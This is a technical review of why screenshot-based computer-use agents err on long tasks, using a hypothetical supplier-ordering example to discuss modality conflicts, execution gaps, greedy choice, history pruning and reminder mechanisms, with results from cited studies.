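Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report either what the image showed or what the caption stated. A model often answered from the same source whichever one it was asked about, but the favoured source differed between models. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a general bias towards text. It also reports that when prompts gave the wrong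 number of objects in counting tasks, models stopped correcting them as the true number grew.

More recent experiments vary the quality of the evidence. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) made either the image or the text harder to read, in four stages, and found that how much models rely on each depends on the task as well as on readability. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) degraded each source separately and measured the probability of the answer that the text supported. This probability changed smoothly along an S-shaped curve as one source became less reliable than the other, though the curves differed between models and datasets. These models therefore don't follow a fixed rule such as "images win".

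If anything, a bias towards text should favour the agent's note. But the supplier example contains no contradiction of this kind, because the page gives no delivery date at all. The agent could accept everything on the page and in the note, and it would still have to notice that the note is decisive. In conflict tests, the model is asked directly about the fact on which the two sources disagree, so it knows what to look for.

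### Reasoning that the action doesn't follow

An agent can also reason correctly and then take an action that doesn't match its reasoning. The cause may be a misplaced click, as described earlier, or the agent may have responded to the current screen instead of following its reasoning. Dong and colleagues used the recorded tasks described above to measure how often this mismatch occurs in phone agents.

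For each step $n$, they compared the agent's action $a_n$ with the recorded action $a_n^*$. They also had a model work out which action the agent's written reasoning $c_n$ implied, and called this $f(c_n)$. An execution gap is a step where the reasoning implies the right action but the agent takes a wrong one:

$$EG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(c_n) = a_n^* \text{ and } a_n \neq a_n^*\}$$

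A reasoning gap is the reverse, where the agent takes the right action although its reasoning implies a different one. On the dataset of Chinese apps, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's reasoning implied the right action in 81.7 percent of steps, but the agent took the right action in only 68.4 percent. Execution gaps occurred in 15.3 percent of steps and reasoning gaps in 2.1 percent. Across six agents and three datasets, execution gaps occurred in 2.3 to 21.8 percent of steps and were usually more common than reasoning gaps.

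These rates may be too high. AgentCPM-GUI, the model that interpreted the reasoning, also saw the screenshot, and it is very good at finding the right action from a screenshot alone. If an agent's reasoning was vague, the interpreter could have supplied the right action itself, and the step would have counted as an execution gap. The interpreter agreed with human reviewers in 77 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the agent and dataset, so its error rate was similar to many of the gaps it measured.

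Comparing an agent's action with a single recorded one also creates problems. In one example from Dong and colleagues, an agent looking for the best-rated table lamp noticed a pop-up offering a 10 percent discount, decided it was in the way and tried to close it. Both its reasoning and its action counted as wrong because the person in the recording had clicked elsewhere. The tests by Ma and colleagues, however, reward closing an irrelevant offer.

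The effect of model size is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues report that the execution gap shrinks as models grow but stays above 10 percent in a 72-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS. But in their detailed results for the same dataset, two 7-billion-parameter versions have a gap of about 9 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that trend.

### Training the action to match the plan

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that reduces execution gaps. In one of its examples, an agent says it will tap a visible plus button but then issues a command to open an app.

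A common training method makes such errors harder to fix. The model produces several responses to the same screen, each consisting of some reasoning and an action, and a program gives each response a reward $R_i$ based on the action. The method then computes an advantage for each response, which is its reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

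Suppose a response with a correct plan and a wrong action has an advantage of −1. Training then makes every token in the response less likely, including those of the plan. PACT identifies responses whose stated plan agrees with a known correct action but whose action doesn't. For the plan's tokens, it replaces $A_i$ with $\max(A_i, 0)$, so the −1 becomes 0 and training no longer makes the plan less likely. The action still receives the −1. PACT also trains the model, given its own reasoning, to prefer the correct action over the wrong one.

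Compared with ordinary training, PACT raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 60.3 to 69.0 percent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and from 40.9 to 44.2 percent on OSWorld. These gains are ten more tasks out of 116 and twelve more out of 369, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Correcting actions without protecting plans raised success less, to 62.9 and 42.6 percent.

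A smaller test shows why this problem differs from forgetting. Cai and colleagues collected 23 steps at which the ordinarily trained model had stated a valid plan and then opened an app instead. All 23 were the first step of a task, so the agent had no history to forget. The researchers then gave each model the same screenshot, instruction and valid reasoning, and asked only for the action, so the plan came immediately before it. The ordinarily trained model chose the right action in 13 of the 23 cases, and the PACT model did so in all 23.

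When an agent forgets across steps, its plan is wrong. At step 60 it writes that A offers the best value and that it will order from A, and then it orders from A. Its action matches its reasoning, so a method that improves agreement between the two has no mismatch to correct. In a further test by Cai and colleagues, the PACT model and a comparison model both acted as they had planned at 24 steps, but the PACT model's plan was correct at only 18 of them.

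An execution gap also doesn't show that the screen caused the error. The agent may have a habit of opening apps, or it may misplace the click. To attribute the error to the screen, a researcher would have to show that the wrong action changes when the page's layout or labels change.

### Choosing one step at a time

The third explanation has a more general form, in which agents favour whatever looks best at the next step and give too little weight to what follows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, call this a step-wise greedy policy. In state $s$, it takes the action with the highest immediate score:

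$$\pi_{greedy}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat{u}(s, a)$$

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action can provably do arbitrarily badly. If one action scores 0.9 and another 0.8, it takes the first, even when the first leads to no reward and the second to an arbitrarily large one.

Their main experiments used knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts, and involved no screens. The agent answers a question by moving between connected facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers studied traps, which are first moves that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. They compared the greedy policy with a method that looks a few moves ahead and with their own method, FLARE, which simulates several possible continuations and uses them to choose only the next move.

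| Method | Fell into the trap at the first move | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When Wang and colleagues forced every method to start with the correct move, the differences in performance disappeared, so most of the damage came from the first choice. The low recovery rate is also worrying for long computer tasks, where an agent may be unable to cancel an early order or restore a deleted file.

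In the supplier example, A's low price and label would give it a high immediate score, and the drawback of ordering from it appears only on 21 March. But the agent in the example has already discovered that drawback, while the agents in these experiments had no earlier finding to ignore. A greedy agent that included its note from step 12 in the score would reject A without looking ahead. An agent that looked ahead could still choose A if its simulation of the order left out the delivery date. Greedy choice more easily explains why an agent might pick A when it first sees the list than why it would return to A after rejecting it.

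Step-by-step reasoning also probably doesn't force a model to be greedy, since the model can think about later consequences before it acts. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, which are presented in text. FLARE succeeded in 77.8 percent of these, compared with 61.3 percent for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. But an agent trained with rewards to reason before acting reached 77.4 percent without FLARE's search. Training may therefore teach an agent to consider the future almost as well as it could with an explicit search.

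### The same screen with and without a rejection

Nearly all of these experiments test agents that haven't made an earlier decision about the options. Ma and colleagues used single screens, and Allouah and colleagues' agents chose from one page they had never seen. The tasks in *RealGUINoise* and *ENVS* lasted at most 10 and 15 steps, respectively. An agent that buys an invented product in such a test has nothing in its context that counts against the product. The results show what attracts an agent that hasn't decided yet, but an agent that rejected A at step 12 might easily resist the same page.

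Two findings partly answer this objection. The page influenced agents even though their context included an instruction to ignore position. In the 427 runs mentioned in the first section, discount banners often overrode agents' deliberate reasoning. But neither finding is quite the right test, because an instruction to ignore position gives no reason against any particular product, and reasoning about what to buy isn't the same as having ruled out a product because it arrives a week late.

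The missing experiment would show an agent the same screen with and without an earlier rejection in its context. A researcher could save a run just before step 60 and make two copies. One would keep the note rejecting A because of the delivery date. The other would have a note of the same length in the same place, rejecting a supplier that isn't on the page. The researcher would then run both many times, with and without the "best value" label, and count the orders from A. A simple model of the result is

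$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta L - \gamma N$$

$p$ is the probability of ordering from A, $L$ is 1 if the label is present, and $N$ is 1 if the note rejects A. $\beta$ is the strength of the label's influence, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the earlier decision's influence. Suppose the agent would order from A half the time without the label or the note, and the label triples the odds. If the note divides the odds by 100, the agent orders from A about 3 percent of the time when both are present. If the note divides them by only 5, it does so about 38 percent of the time. No published experiment seems to have measured $\gamma$ for a screenshot agent, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

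Two variations would help separate the explanations. In the first, the researcher would move the note to step 59, immediately before the choice. If the agent still often ordered from A, the note's distance from the choice would be an unlikely cause, and the harness couldn't have lost the note. In the second, the results page would show "Delivery: 21 March" next to A's price. If this stopped the orders when moving the note had not, the agent could apply the deadline, but only to facts visible on the current page.

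## Fourth explanation: the reason was not kept, and whether more history helps

The first three explanations can all apply while the agent's note about supplier A is still in the context. In the fourth, the note is gone by step 60 because the harness has dropped the old screenshots, the past reasoning or both. The model then chooses a supplier without any record of having ruled one out.

An investigator can check this explanation without running an experiment if the harness saved the input it sent to the model at step 60. Searching that input for "21 March" will show whether the date was there. If the date and the rejection are both missing, the model can't have given them too little weight. If both are present, something else caused the order.

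Missing information also puts a hard limit on what the model can do. Let $x$ stand for everything that happened before step $t$, and $f$ for the harness's rule for what to pass back, so that $h_t = f(x)$. Now imagine a second run, $x'$, in which A's shipping page gave 12 March but the agent went on comparing suppliers anyway. If the harness drops everything that distinguishes the two runs, then $f(x) = f(x')$, and for every action $a$

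$$\pi(a \mid I, f(x), o_t) = \pi(a \mid I, f(x'), o_t)$$

The agent is equally likely to order from A whether A is a week late or on time, and this would be true of any model, however capable.

However, a capable model could reopen the shipping details before ordering, since it still has the deadline. Losing the reason for rejecting A explains why the agent considers A again, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent orders without checking. Ordering without checking would be a mistake even if the agent had never seen A before.

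### What three designs leave of step 12

The full record of step 12 contains a screenshot of A's shipping details, some reasoning ("A delivers on 21 March, after the deadline of 14 March, so A is out") and an action, such as a click on the back button. Harnesses shorten this record in different ways.

The simplest design is a sliding window, which keeps the latest turns in full and deletes everything older. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test agents on professional engineering software. Its harness gives the model the latest 15 turns, with both the observations and the model's own output, but no summary of earlier turns. In the supplier example, the agent's history at step 60 would begin around step 45 and contain nothing about A.

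Some *EngiWorld* tasks allow 300 turns, so an agent can spend most of a run without its early findings. None of the seven models completed any task that required using several programs through the graphical interface. The window may have contributed, but the models also failed nearly all the multi-program tasks on the command line, which took fewer turns. Gao and colleagues examined four of the multi-program failures and traced two to the transfer of data between programs. In one, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it.

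A second design keeps the actions but drops the reasoning. The history at step 60 would then show that the agent opened A's shipping details and went back to the results, but not what it found there. This could be worse than no record, because an agent that sees it has already checked A's shipping may assume that A passed and skip the two clicks that would have corrected the mistake.

Other harnesses keep a summary. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GUI-Owl, a model that operates phones and computers from screenshots. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning, a short "conclusion" with the key information, and an action. The harness stores only the conclusion, usually along with the latest one to three images. The decision about supplier A is therefore kept only if the conclusion includes it. "Checked the shipping details for supplier A" and "Ruled out supplier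 A, which delivers on 21 March" are both accurate, but only the second is useful at step 60, because it records the rejection and the reason for it.

A summary can also record that an option was rejected without recording why. If the stored sentence is just "Supplier A is unsuitable", the agent will probably avoid A at step 60. But if it finds an express service at step 45, it can't tell that the new delivery date removes the objection, so it may refuse A when it should reconsider.

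Ye and colleagues also built a version with several cooperating agents, one of which takes notes. After a successful step, the note-taking agent saves important content from the screen, such as codes and credentials. It could save A's delivery date, which is on the screen, but the decision to reject A is only in the agent's reasoning.

Some harnesses repeatedly rewrite a single summary of the whole run, and each rewrite is another chance to lose a detail. Suppose the harness rewrites the summary every ten steps, and each rewrite has a 95 percent chance of keeping the reason for rejecting A. The chance that the reason survives the five rewrites at steps 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 is $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent. GUI-Owl's method avoids this problem because it writes each conclusion once and never rewrites it.

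### How Qwen-CUA prunes screenshots

*Qwen-CUA*, as noted earlier, keeps all its text but at most 20 screenshots, and replaces older ones ten at a time.

In the supplier example, the first replacement happens at step 21 and removes the screenshots from steps 1 to 10. The model then has 11 screenshots, and the number grows back to 20 by step 30. At step 31, the harness removes the screenshots from steps 11 to 20, including the one of A's shipping details. By step 60, the model has the screenshots from steps 41 to 60 and the text of every step.

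Removing ten screenshots at a time saves computation, because a model can reuse its calculations for the beginning of an input if that part hasn't changed since the last step. If the harness removed one screenshot at every step, the model would have to process much of the input again each time. With *Qwen-CUA*'s rule, this happens only once every ten steps.

The developers used the same rule in training. They cut long practice runs into slices, each with its older screenshots replaced, and gave every slice the whole run's reward. This trained the model to make late decisions when only text remained from the early steps.

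If the agent wrote down why it rejected A, *Qwen-CUA*'s rule preserves the reason, so the fourth explanation can't account for an order from A. That explanation would still apply if the agent looked at the date and wrote only "I'll look at other suppliers". Keeping all the text doesn't make an agent reliable on long tasks. *Qwen-CUA* completed 18.5 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, although its failures on the rest may have many other causes.

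### Experiments with more and less history

If lost history causes errors, agents should do better when the harness keeps more of it. Several groups have tested this by varying the window size, mostly with screenshot agents.

*REVISION* (Abaskohi, He and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to work with different numbers of screenshots after removing the parts that repeat. The method divides each screenshot into small patches. A small classifier compares each patch with the one in the same place in the previous screenshot and deletes the newer patch if nothing has changed. Only the oldest screenshot in the window stays whole. On OSWorld, an average of 56 percent of each screenshot's patches were repeats. With five screenshots, the method cut the input from 15,071 to 6,963 tokens per step.

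In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested four models on 361 OSWorld tasks. All four were small enough to run on a company's own hardware. Ye and colleagues varied the number of images for GUI-Owl, and Gao and colleagues varied the number of turns for three large models. *OpenWebRL* compares one screenshot with two for a 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites.

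In the table, the number of screenshots includes the current one. OSWorld scores from Abaskohi and colleagues are for a limit of 100 steps.

| Source | Model | Task | Window | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abaskohi and colleagues | ReVision, repeated patches removed | OSWorld | 3, 5, 9 screenshots | 30.5, 34.0, 38.4 |
| | ReVision, full screenshots | OSWorld | 3, 5, 9 screenshots | 32.2, 32.3, 29.4 |
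| | ReVision, repeated patches removed | WebTailBench (web tasks) | 3, 5, 9 screenshots | 35.2, 40.2, 48.9 |
| | ReVision, full screenshots | WebTailBench | 3, 5, 9 screenshots | 36.3, 36.0, 35.1 |
| | OpenCUA | OSWorld | 1, 3, 5 screenshots | 26.0, 32.2, 32.5 |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | 1, 3, 5 screenshots | 27.1, 28.5, 28.8 |
| Lee and Choi | Four small models | OSWorld | 1, 2, 5, 9 screenshots | about 18, over 25, 28.6, 27.2 |
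| Ye and colleagues | GUI-Owl-7B | OSWorld-Verified | Increasing number of past screenshots | Rose steadily |
| *OpenWebRL* | OpenWebRL-4B, 15-step training | WebVoyager | 1, 2 screenshots | 70.1, 68.2 |
| | | Online-Mind2Web | 1, 2 screenshots | 65.0, 65.3 |
| | | DeepShop | 1, 2 screenshots | 63.3, 59.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Engineering software, graphical and command-line | 5, 10, 15 turns | Rose throughout |
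| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 5, 10, 15 turns | Little change after 10 |
| | Kimi K3 | Same | 5, 10, 15 turns | Highest at 10 |

In Lee and Choi's row, the first two figures are averages over the four models, but it is unclear whether the last two are averages or belong to a single model.

The improvement from 30.5 to 34.0 percent with ReVision depends on removing the repeated patches. When full screenshots were kept, going from three screenshots to five made almost no difference, and nine did worse than three. ReVision scored lower than full screenshots when the window held only three images.

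### Why the results disagree

The size of the window explains part of the disagreement, because the first past screenshot or two often help a lot and later ones add little. In Lee and Choi's experiment, agents with no history often fell into loops. One kept clicking the same menu items because nothing in its input showed that it had already clicked them. With four past screenshots, an agent got through the same sequence and finished the task.

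With still longer histories, fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, but more ended because it wrongly declared the task finished. The extra screenshots helped it keep moving but didn't make it much better at judging whether the task was complete. *CANDID*, described earlier, found loops at nearly every history length it tested, so a longer window doesn't reliably prevent them.

How much text the harness keeps also matters. *OpenWebRL*'s agent always receives all its past reasoning, its past actions and short messages about what each action did. A version trained and tested without the past reasoning scored 55.5 percent on WebVoyager (down 14.6 points), 41.3 percent on Online-Mind2Web (down 23.7) and 54.7 percent on DeepShop (down 8.6). Removing the messages about each action lowered scores by 5 to 8 points. Adding a second screenshot had a much smaller and less consistent effect,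 and it increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours.

This is the most direct evidence that dropping past reasoning harms a screenshot agent. It doesn't show that forgotten rejections cause the harm, because an agent without its past reasoning also loses its plan and has to work out what to do afresh at every step. DeepShop is the closest of the three benchmarks to the supplier example, since its tasks involve choosing products that meet several conditions. If forgotten rejections were the main problem, the loss should arguably have been largest on DeepShop, but it was smallest there.

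Retained text may also explain why Lee and Choi found such a large benefit from the first past screenshot. They describe the history as past actions and screenshots together, so an agent with no history probably had no record of its actions either. Abaskohi and colleagues tested versions of the same four models but always kept all the past reasoning and actions. With only the current screenshot and a limit of 15 steps, the models averaged 26.4 percent, compared with about 18 percent in Lee and Choi's tests. The two setups may differ in other ways, but this is roughly the difference one would expect if text can provide much of the benefit of a past screenshot.

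GUI-Owl fits the same pattern because it keeps only a short conclusion from each step, so screenshots can add more information. Ye and colleagues attribute the benefit to comparing consecutive screens, which helps the model see what changed and correct an action that keeps failing. Both uses depend on recent screenshots rather than old decisions.

But retained text can't be the whole explanation, because ReVision kept all the reasoning and still improved with up to nine screenshots. Redundancy seems to matter here, since performance peaked at around seven full screenshots but kept improving until around eleven when repeated patches were removed. In both cases, improvement stopped at about 23,000 tokens of context, which gives some support to the first explanation.

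Abaskohi and colleagues trained the model on filtered screenshots and switched the filter off for the test, so it may have been worse at using full screenshots than a model trained on them. This probably matters little to the comparison at three and five images, where OpenCUA, which normally works with full screenshots, scored almost the same, but there is no such check at nine images.

Training also affects the result. Abaskohi and colleagues trained a separate model for each window size and found that models did best with the size they had trained on, though a different size lowered performance only modestly. When they instead kept the current screenshot whole and removed repeated patches from the older ones, success on OSWorld with nine screenshots fell from 38.4 to 27.8 percent. They suggest that a complete current screenshot lets the model rely less on its history, whereas an incomplete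 one forces it to use the earlier screenshots. If so, the tendency to choose from the current screen, which is the third explanation for the order from A, comes partly from training and could change with different training.

Gao and colleagues didn't retrain their models, and the best history length varied between them. For Kimi K3, lengthening the history from 10 to 15 turns raised the cost by about half, and the model scored zero on 11 tasks where it had earned points with 10 turns. The longer history contained everything in the shorter one, so missing information can't explain these losses. Dilution, copying or ordinary variation between runs could explain them.

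None of these experiments tests a gap as long as the one in the supplier example. To keep A's shipping page in context at step 60, the window would have to hold 49 screenshots, or about 132,000 tokens at full resolution, but the longest window in the table holds 15 turns. The tasks are also short. Abaskohi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 took about 17 steps on average for OSWorld tasks and about 22 for WebTailBench tasks, so a window of nine screenshots covers a large part of a typical run. The experiments show how much agents benefit from remembering the last few screens, but they provide little evidence about whether remembering a decision from 48 steps earlier would help.

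### Screenshots from other runs

Some agents have a different kind of visual memory, made up of screenshots from earlier runs, often on other tasks. When the agent reaches a similar situation, the harness retrieves a few of these and adds them to the context as examples. They don't record the agent's own decisions, so they can't restore the reason for rejecting A, but using them does show how additional images affect an agent's choices.

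Choi and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. They took examples from AgentNet, a collection of recorded computer tasks, and compared full screenshots with images cropped to the part of the screen that an action had changed. Their own method, AGMem, also uses crops, but it divides the task into subtasks and retrieves only steps that match the current subtask. If the agent seems to have made an error, AGMem retrieves examples of how to recover from similar errors.

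The table gives the success rate and the rate of each kind of failure, in percent. One run can contain several kinds of failure. A missed hidden operation means the agent didn't do something that isn't visible on the screen, such as opening a menu to find the right command.

| Memory | Success | Cognitive failure | Misread screen | Missed hidden operation | Misplaced click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
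| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Crops | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| AGMem | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

Full screenshots reduced cognitive failures and misread screens, but they made the agent worse at finding hidden operations and at clicking in the right place. Overall, the agent succeeded on only about seven more tasks, which could be due to chance. In one task, adding a transition effect to a slide, the agent found the right icon with a full screenshot from an earlier run but clicked in the wrong place. It clicked correctly when given a crop of the icon instead.

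Cropping alone helped with hidden operations but left more misplaced clicks than no memory. Only AGMem reduced all four kinds of failure. Its advantage can't be attributed to smaller images alone, because it also changes how the harness selects examples. There was no benefit on 50 web tasks from the WebForge benchmark, where the agent completed one task (2 percent) whether it had no memory, full screenshots or AGMem.

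The increase in missed hidden operations is worrying for the supplier example because A's delivery date is hidden two clicks away. An agent that has lost its note about A needs to reopen the shipping details, and full screenshots made the agent more likely to miss this kind of step. Choi and colleagues also describe agents following retrieved examples too closely, as if they were templates. A screenshot from an earlier run in which the company bought from A without trouble could therefore encourage an agent to buy from A again.

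### Looking back and choosing what to keep

A harness can store old screenshots outside the context and let the agent retrieve one when it needs the details, instead of adding them to every step. PAL-UI ("planning with active look-back") does this and also condenses past screens into text. Lee and Choi's own agents gained little from longer histories, so they think small models need selective memory, and they cite PAL-UI as an example.

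With this design, the number of steps between the decision and the order matters much less. At step 60, the agent could retrieve A's shipping page as easily as the page from step 59, and doing so would add only one screenshot to the context.

But the agent first has to realise that it should look. The results page gives no sign that an old screen is worth retrieving, so the hint would have to come from the condensed text. If that text records A's delivery problem, the agent may not need the screenshot at all. If it records only the visit to A's page, the agent has to work out that the visit is relevant. Retrieval on demand is therefore most useful for recovering a detail the agent knows it has seen, such as supplier B's exact price.

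MementoGUI learns what to keep instead of following a fixed rule such as "the latest three screenshots". In principle, it could learn to keep rejections, even those the agent hasn't used for dozens of steps. Whether it does depends on its training tasks. If agents rarely encounter a rejected option again in training, forgetting the rejection has little effect on their results, so the system gets little training signal to keep it. Short tasks like those in OSWorld would probably include few such encounters. Long shopping tasks in which the same suppliers keep reappearing would be more suitable.

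### Whether a picture can carry a reason

Even a perfect visual memory would store only what was on the screen. The screenshot from step 12 shows that supplier A delivers on 21 March, but not that the agent rejected A, because the agent made that decision in its reasoning.

In this example, the screenshot may still be enough. The deadline is in the instruction, so an agent that looks at both can work out again that A is too late, even if it doesn't remember rejecting A. This works because the reason depends on one fact from one page and one condition that is always in the context.

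Many reasons are harder to recover from pictures. If the agent had rejected A because B offered the same equipment with a longer warranty, it would need pictures of both pages and would have to know which parts to compare. If it had rejected A because the seller's page never mentioned a warranty, it would have to notice the omission again in a picture that looks like any other product page. Without a note of the reason, a stored picture of A could even count in A's favour, since it shows the right product at a good price and suggests that the agent was once interested in it.

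Reducing the size of images also causes problems. If the agent opens the shipping details and only the part of the page that changed is kept, the crop might contain "21 March" but not the supplier's name. Abaskohi and colleagues warn that their filter may delete patches that matter later, especially when the change is small or the text is dense. For example, if the agent selects a different shipping option and the date changes from 21 to 12 March, only a couple of characters on the screen change.

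A text note can record both the verdict and the reason, but it also preserves any mistake the agent made when writing it. If the date on the page was 12 March and the agent misread it, the agent will rely on the note and keep ruling out the best supplier for the rest of the run. Once the screenshot is gone, the agent can't discover the error without visiting the page again.

A harness could keep both the verdict and the reason in a short note. The verdict, delivery date, deadline and step number need perhaps 50 tokens, compared with about 2,700 for a full screenshot. If the harness also stores the screenshots outside the context, the agent can use the step number to retrieve the page and check the date when a decision depends on it.

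## Whether reminders keep an agent to its decision

A note explaining why the agent rejected supplier A can prevent the order only if the model receives it at step 60 and acts on it. The harness can deliver the note as a reminder, which is text it adds to the context during a task to restate a goal, constraint or earlier finding. Reminders differ in content, timing and who writes them. Few experiments vary only one of these, so it is often unclear which one made the difference.

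### Two reminders for supplier A

Suppose the harness adds a goal reminder just before step 60:

> The task is to buy the equipment at a good price, with delivery by 14 March.

The agent probably already has this sentence from the user's instruction. The results page shows A's price and its "best value" label but no delivery date, so the agent can fully accept the reminder and still order from A.

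If the harness has dropped the record of step 12, the agent is equally likely to order from A whether A is late or on time. A goal reminder doesn't change that, because its wording is the same in both cases. But if the reminder makes the agent careful enough to reopen the shipping details, the agent will find the date and avoid the mistake.

A constraint reminder, such as "check the delivery date before ordering", makes the agent more likely to do that check. The reminder could still fail if the history shows that the agent visited a product's shipping page but doesn't include the delivery date, because the agent may assume that the product passed the check.

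A reasoned reminder includes the missing fact:

> At step 12, A's shipping details listed a delivery date of 21 March, a week after the deadline. Don't order from A unless that date has changed.

With a reminder, the agent no longer has to work out that an old finding matters to its current choice. However, someone or something has to record the finding at step 12, and if the agent misread the date, the reminder will repeat the error.

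Strong agents may not need goal reminders much. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) examined coding agents that built browser games over runs of about a thousand model calls, with the harness compacting the context several times per run. A language model reviewed operations sampled from each quarter of every run and found no drift from the goal in any configuration. In the few real violations, agents broke instructions about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan. An order from supplier A might well pass such a review, since the agent would still be trying to buy the right equipment.

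### Goal reminders in short conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested goal reminders in *Drift No More?*, using text-only conversations. They compared each model with GPT-4.1, which received the user's goal and the same conversation. At turn $t$, the tested model gives each possible next token $y$ a probability $q_t(y)$, and GPT-4.1 gives it $p_t(y)$. The researchers measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

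$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and large if the tested model gives a high probability to an option that GPT-4.1 gives a low one. Suppose the only options are suppliers A and B. If GPT-4.1 gives A a probability of 5 percent and the tested model gives it 60 percent, the divergence is $0.6 \ln 12 + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.95) \approx 1.14$. If GPT-4.1 also gave A 60 percent, the divergence would be zero, even though both models would probably order from A, the wrong supplier. The divergence therefore measures how closely a model matches GPT-4.1, which may be wrong.

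Dongre and colleagues describe drift with a recurrence:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change in divergence, $\eta_t$ is random noise no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate where the divergence settles, they fitted the line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. The expected change is zero at the equilibrium $D^* = -a/b$.

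For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders (from $a$ = 29.202 and $b$ = −1.432) and 17.6 with them. These figures apparently come from an eight-turn writing task with reminders at turns 3 and 6. The model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote.

The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is weak evidence. Llama 3.1 70B's estimate rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The fitted line for the smaller model also doesn't describe a stable equilibrium. Subtracting $D^*$ from both sides gives

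$$D_{t+1} - D^* = (1 + b)(D_t - D^*)$$

so the divergence settles only if $b$ is between −2 and 0. With reminders, $b$ was −2.444. If that line were accurate, every departure from 17.6 would change sign and grow by 44 percent at the next turn. An eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to fit, so the slope may simply be a poor estimate.

The 70B model's negative slopes (−1.05 and −1.01) are evidence against drift that builds up steadily, at least over eight turns, but they don't show that anything pulls the model back towards its goal. If the divergence at each turn were pure noise around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would also be about −1.

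Another problem with the writing task is that the user asked for the changes, whereas nobody asks the purchasing agent to ignore the deadline. A model that became more conversational was therefore partly following instructions, and the reminder specified which instruction to follow.

A second experiment gives better support for goal reminders. The same researchers had models play customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, and restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent in all three models. Another language model rated how well the replies fitted the goal, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. But these were short dialogues with older models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the benefit may differ in size for a current agent at step 60.

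Dongre and colleagues also give an upper limit on the distance from equilibrium, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and an average reminder strength $\bar\delta$:

$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t |D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon - \bar\delta}{1 - \lambda}$$

This formula can't be right as printed. Its left-hand side is an absolute value, which is never negative, but if reminders are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative and the right-hand side eventually becomes negative too. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$, $\bar\delta = 2$ and a starting distance of 4, the right-hand side is −1.5 at turn 3.

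The error comes from putting absolute values around an inequality that holds only in one direction. For reminders of constant strength $\delta$, their assumptions give

$$D_t - D^* \le \lambda^t (D_0 - D^*) + \frac{(1 - \lambda^t)(\epsilon - \delta)}{1 - \lambda}$$

where $D^*$ is the equilibrium without reminders. In the same example, starting 4 above $D^*$, the divergence would be at least 1.25 below it by turn 3. The corrected version supports the claim that strong reminders lower drift, provided that the assumptions hold.

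### A second model that keeps the record

Researchers at Meta tested reminders about things an agent had found out for itself, a case closer to the supplier example. *Remember When It Matters* uses the term "behavioral state decay" for when an agent forgets requirements, facts about the environment, failed attempts or diagnoses of errors, whether or not the information is still in its context. The term therefore covers both the first and fourth explanations, and a remedy that works doesn't show which was the cause.

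The remedy is a second model, called the memory agent, which runs alongside the agent doing the task:

1. At each step, the memory agent receives the task description, the latest eight messages and its current memory bank.
2. It adds, updates or deletes entries in the bank. One part holds stable facts, and another holds attempts and their outcomes, including failed commands and ruled-out hypotheses. A third part is a private record of progress that the main agent never receives.
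3. It either writes a short reminder based on the bank or stays silent.
4. The harness adds any reminder to the main agent's next input only, so old reminders don't pile up.

In the supplier example, the memory agent could record at step 12 that supplier A delivers a week late. By step 60, step 12 would no longer be among the latest eight messages, so a reminder would depend on the entry in the memory bank.

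The tests used text, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent, or from 32 to 39 of 85 tasks. Opus 4.6's own success rate rose by 2.4 percentage points, or two tasks. Each task was attempted only once, so the two-task gain could easily be chance, and chance may explain part of the seven-task gain.

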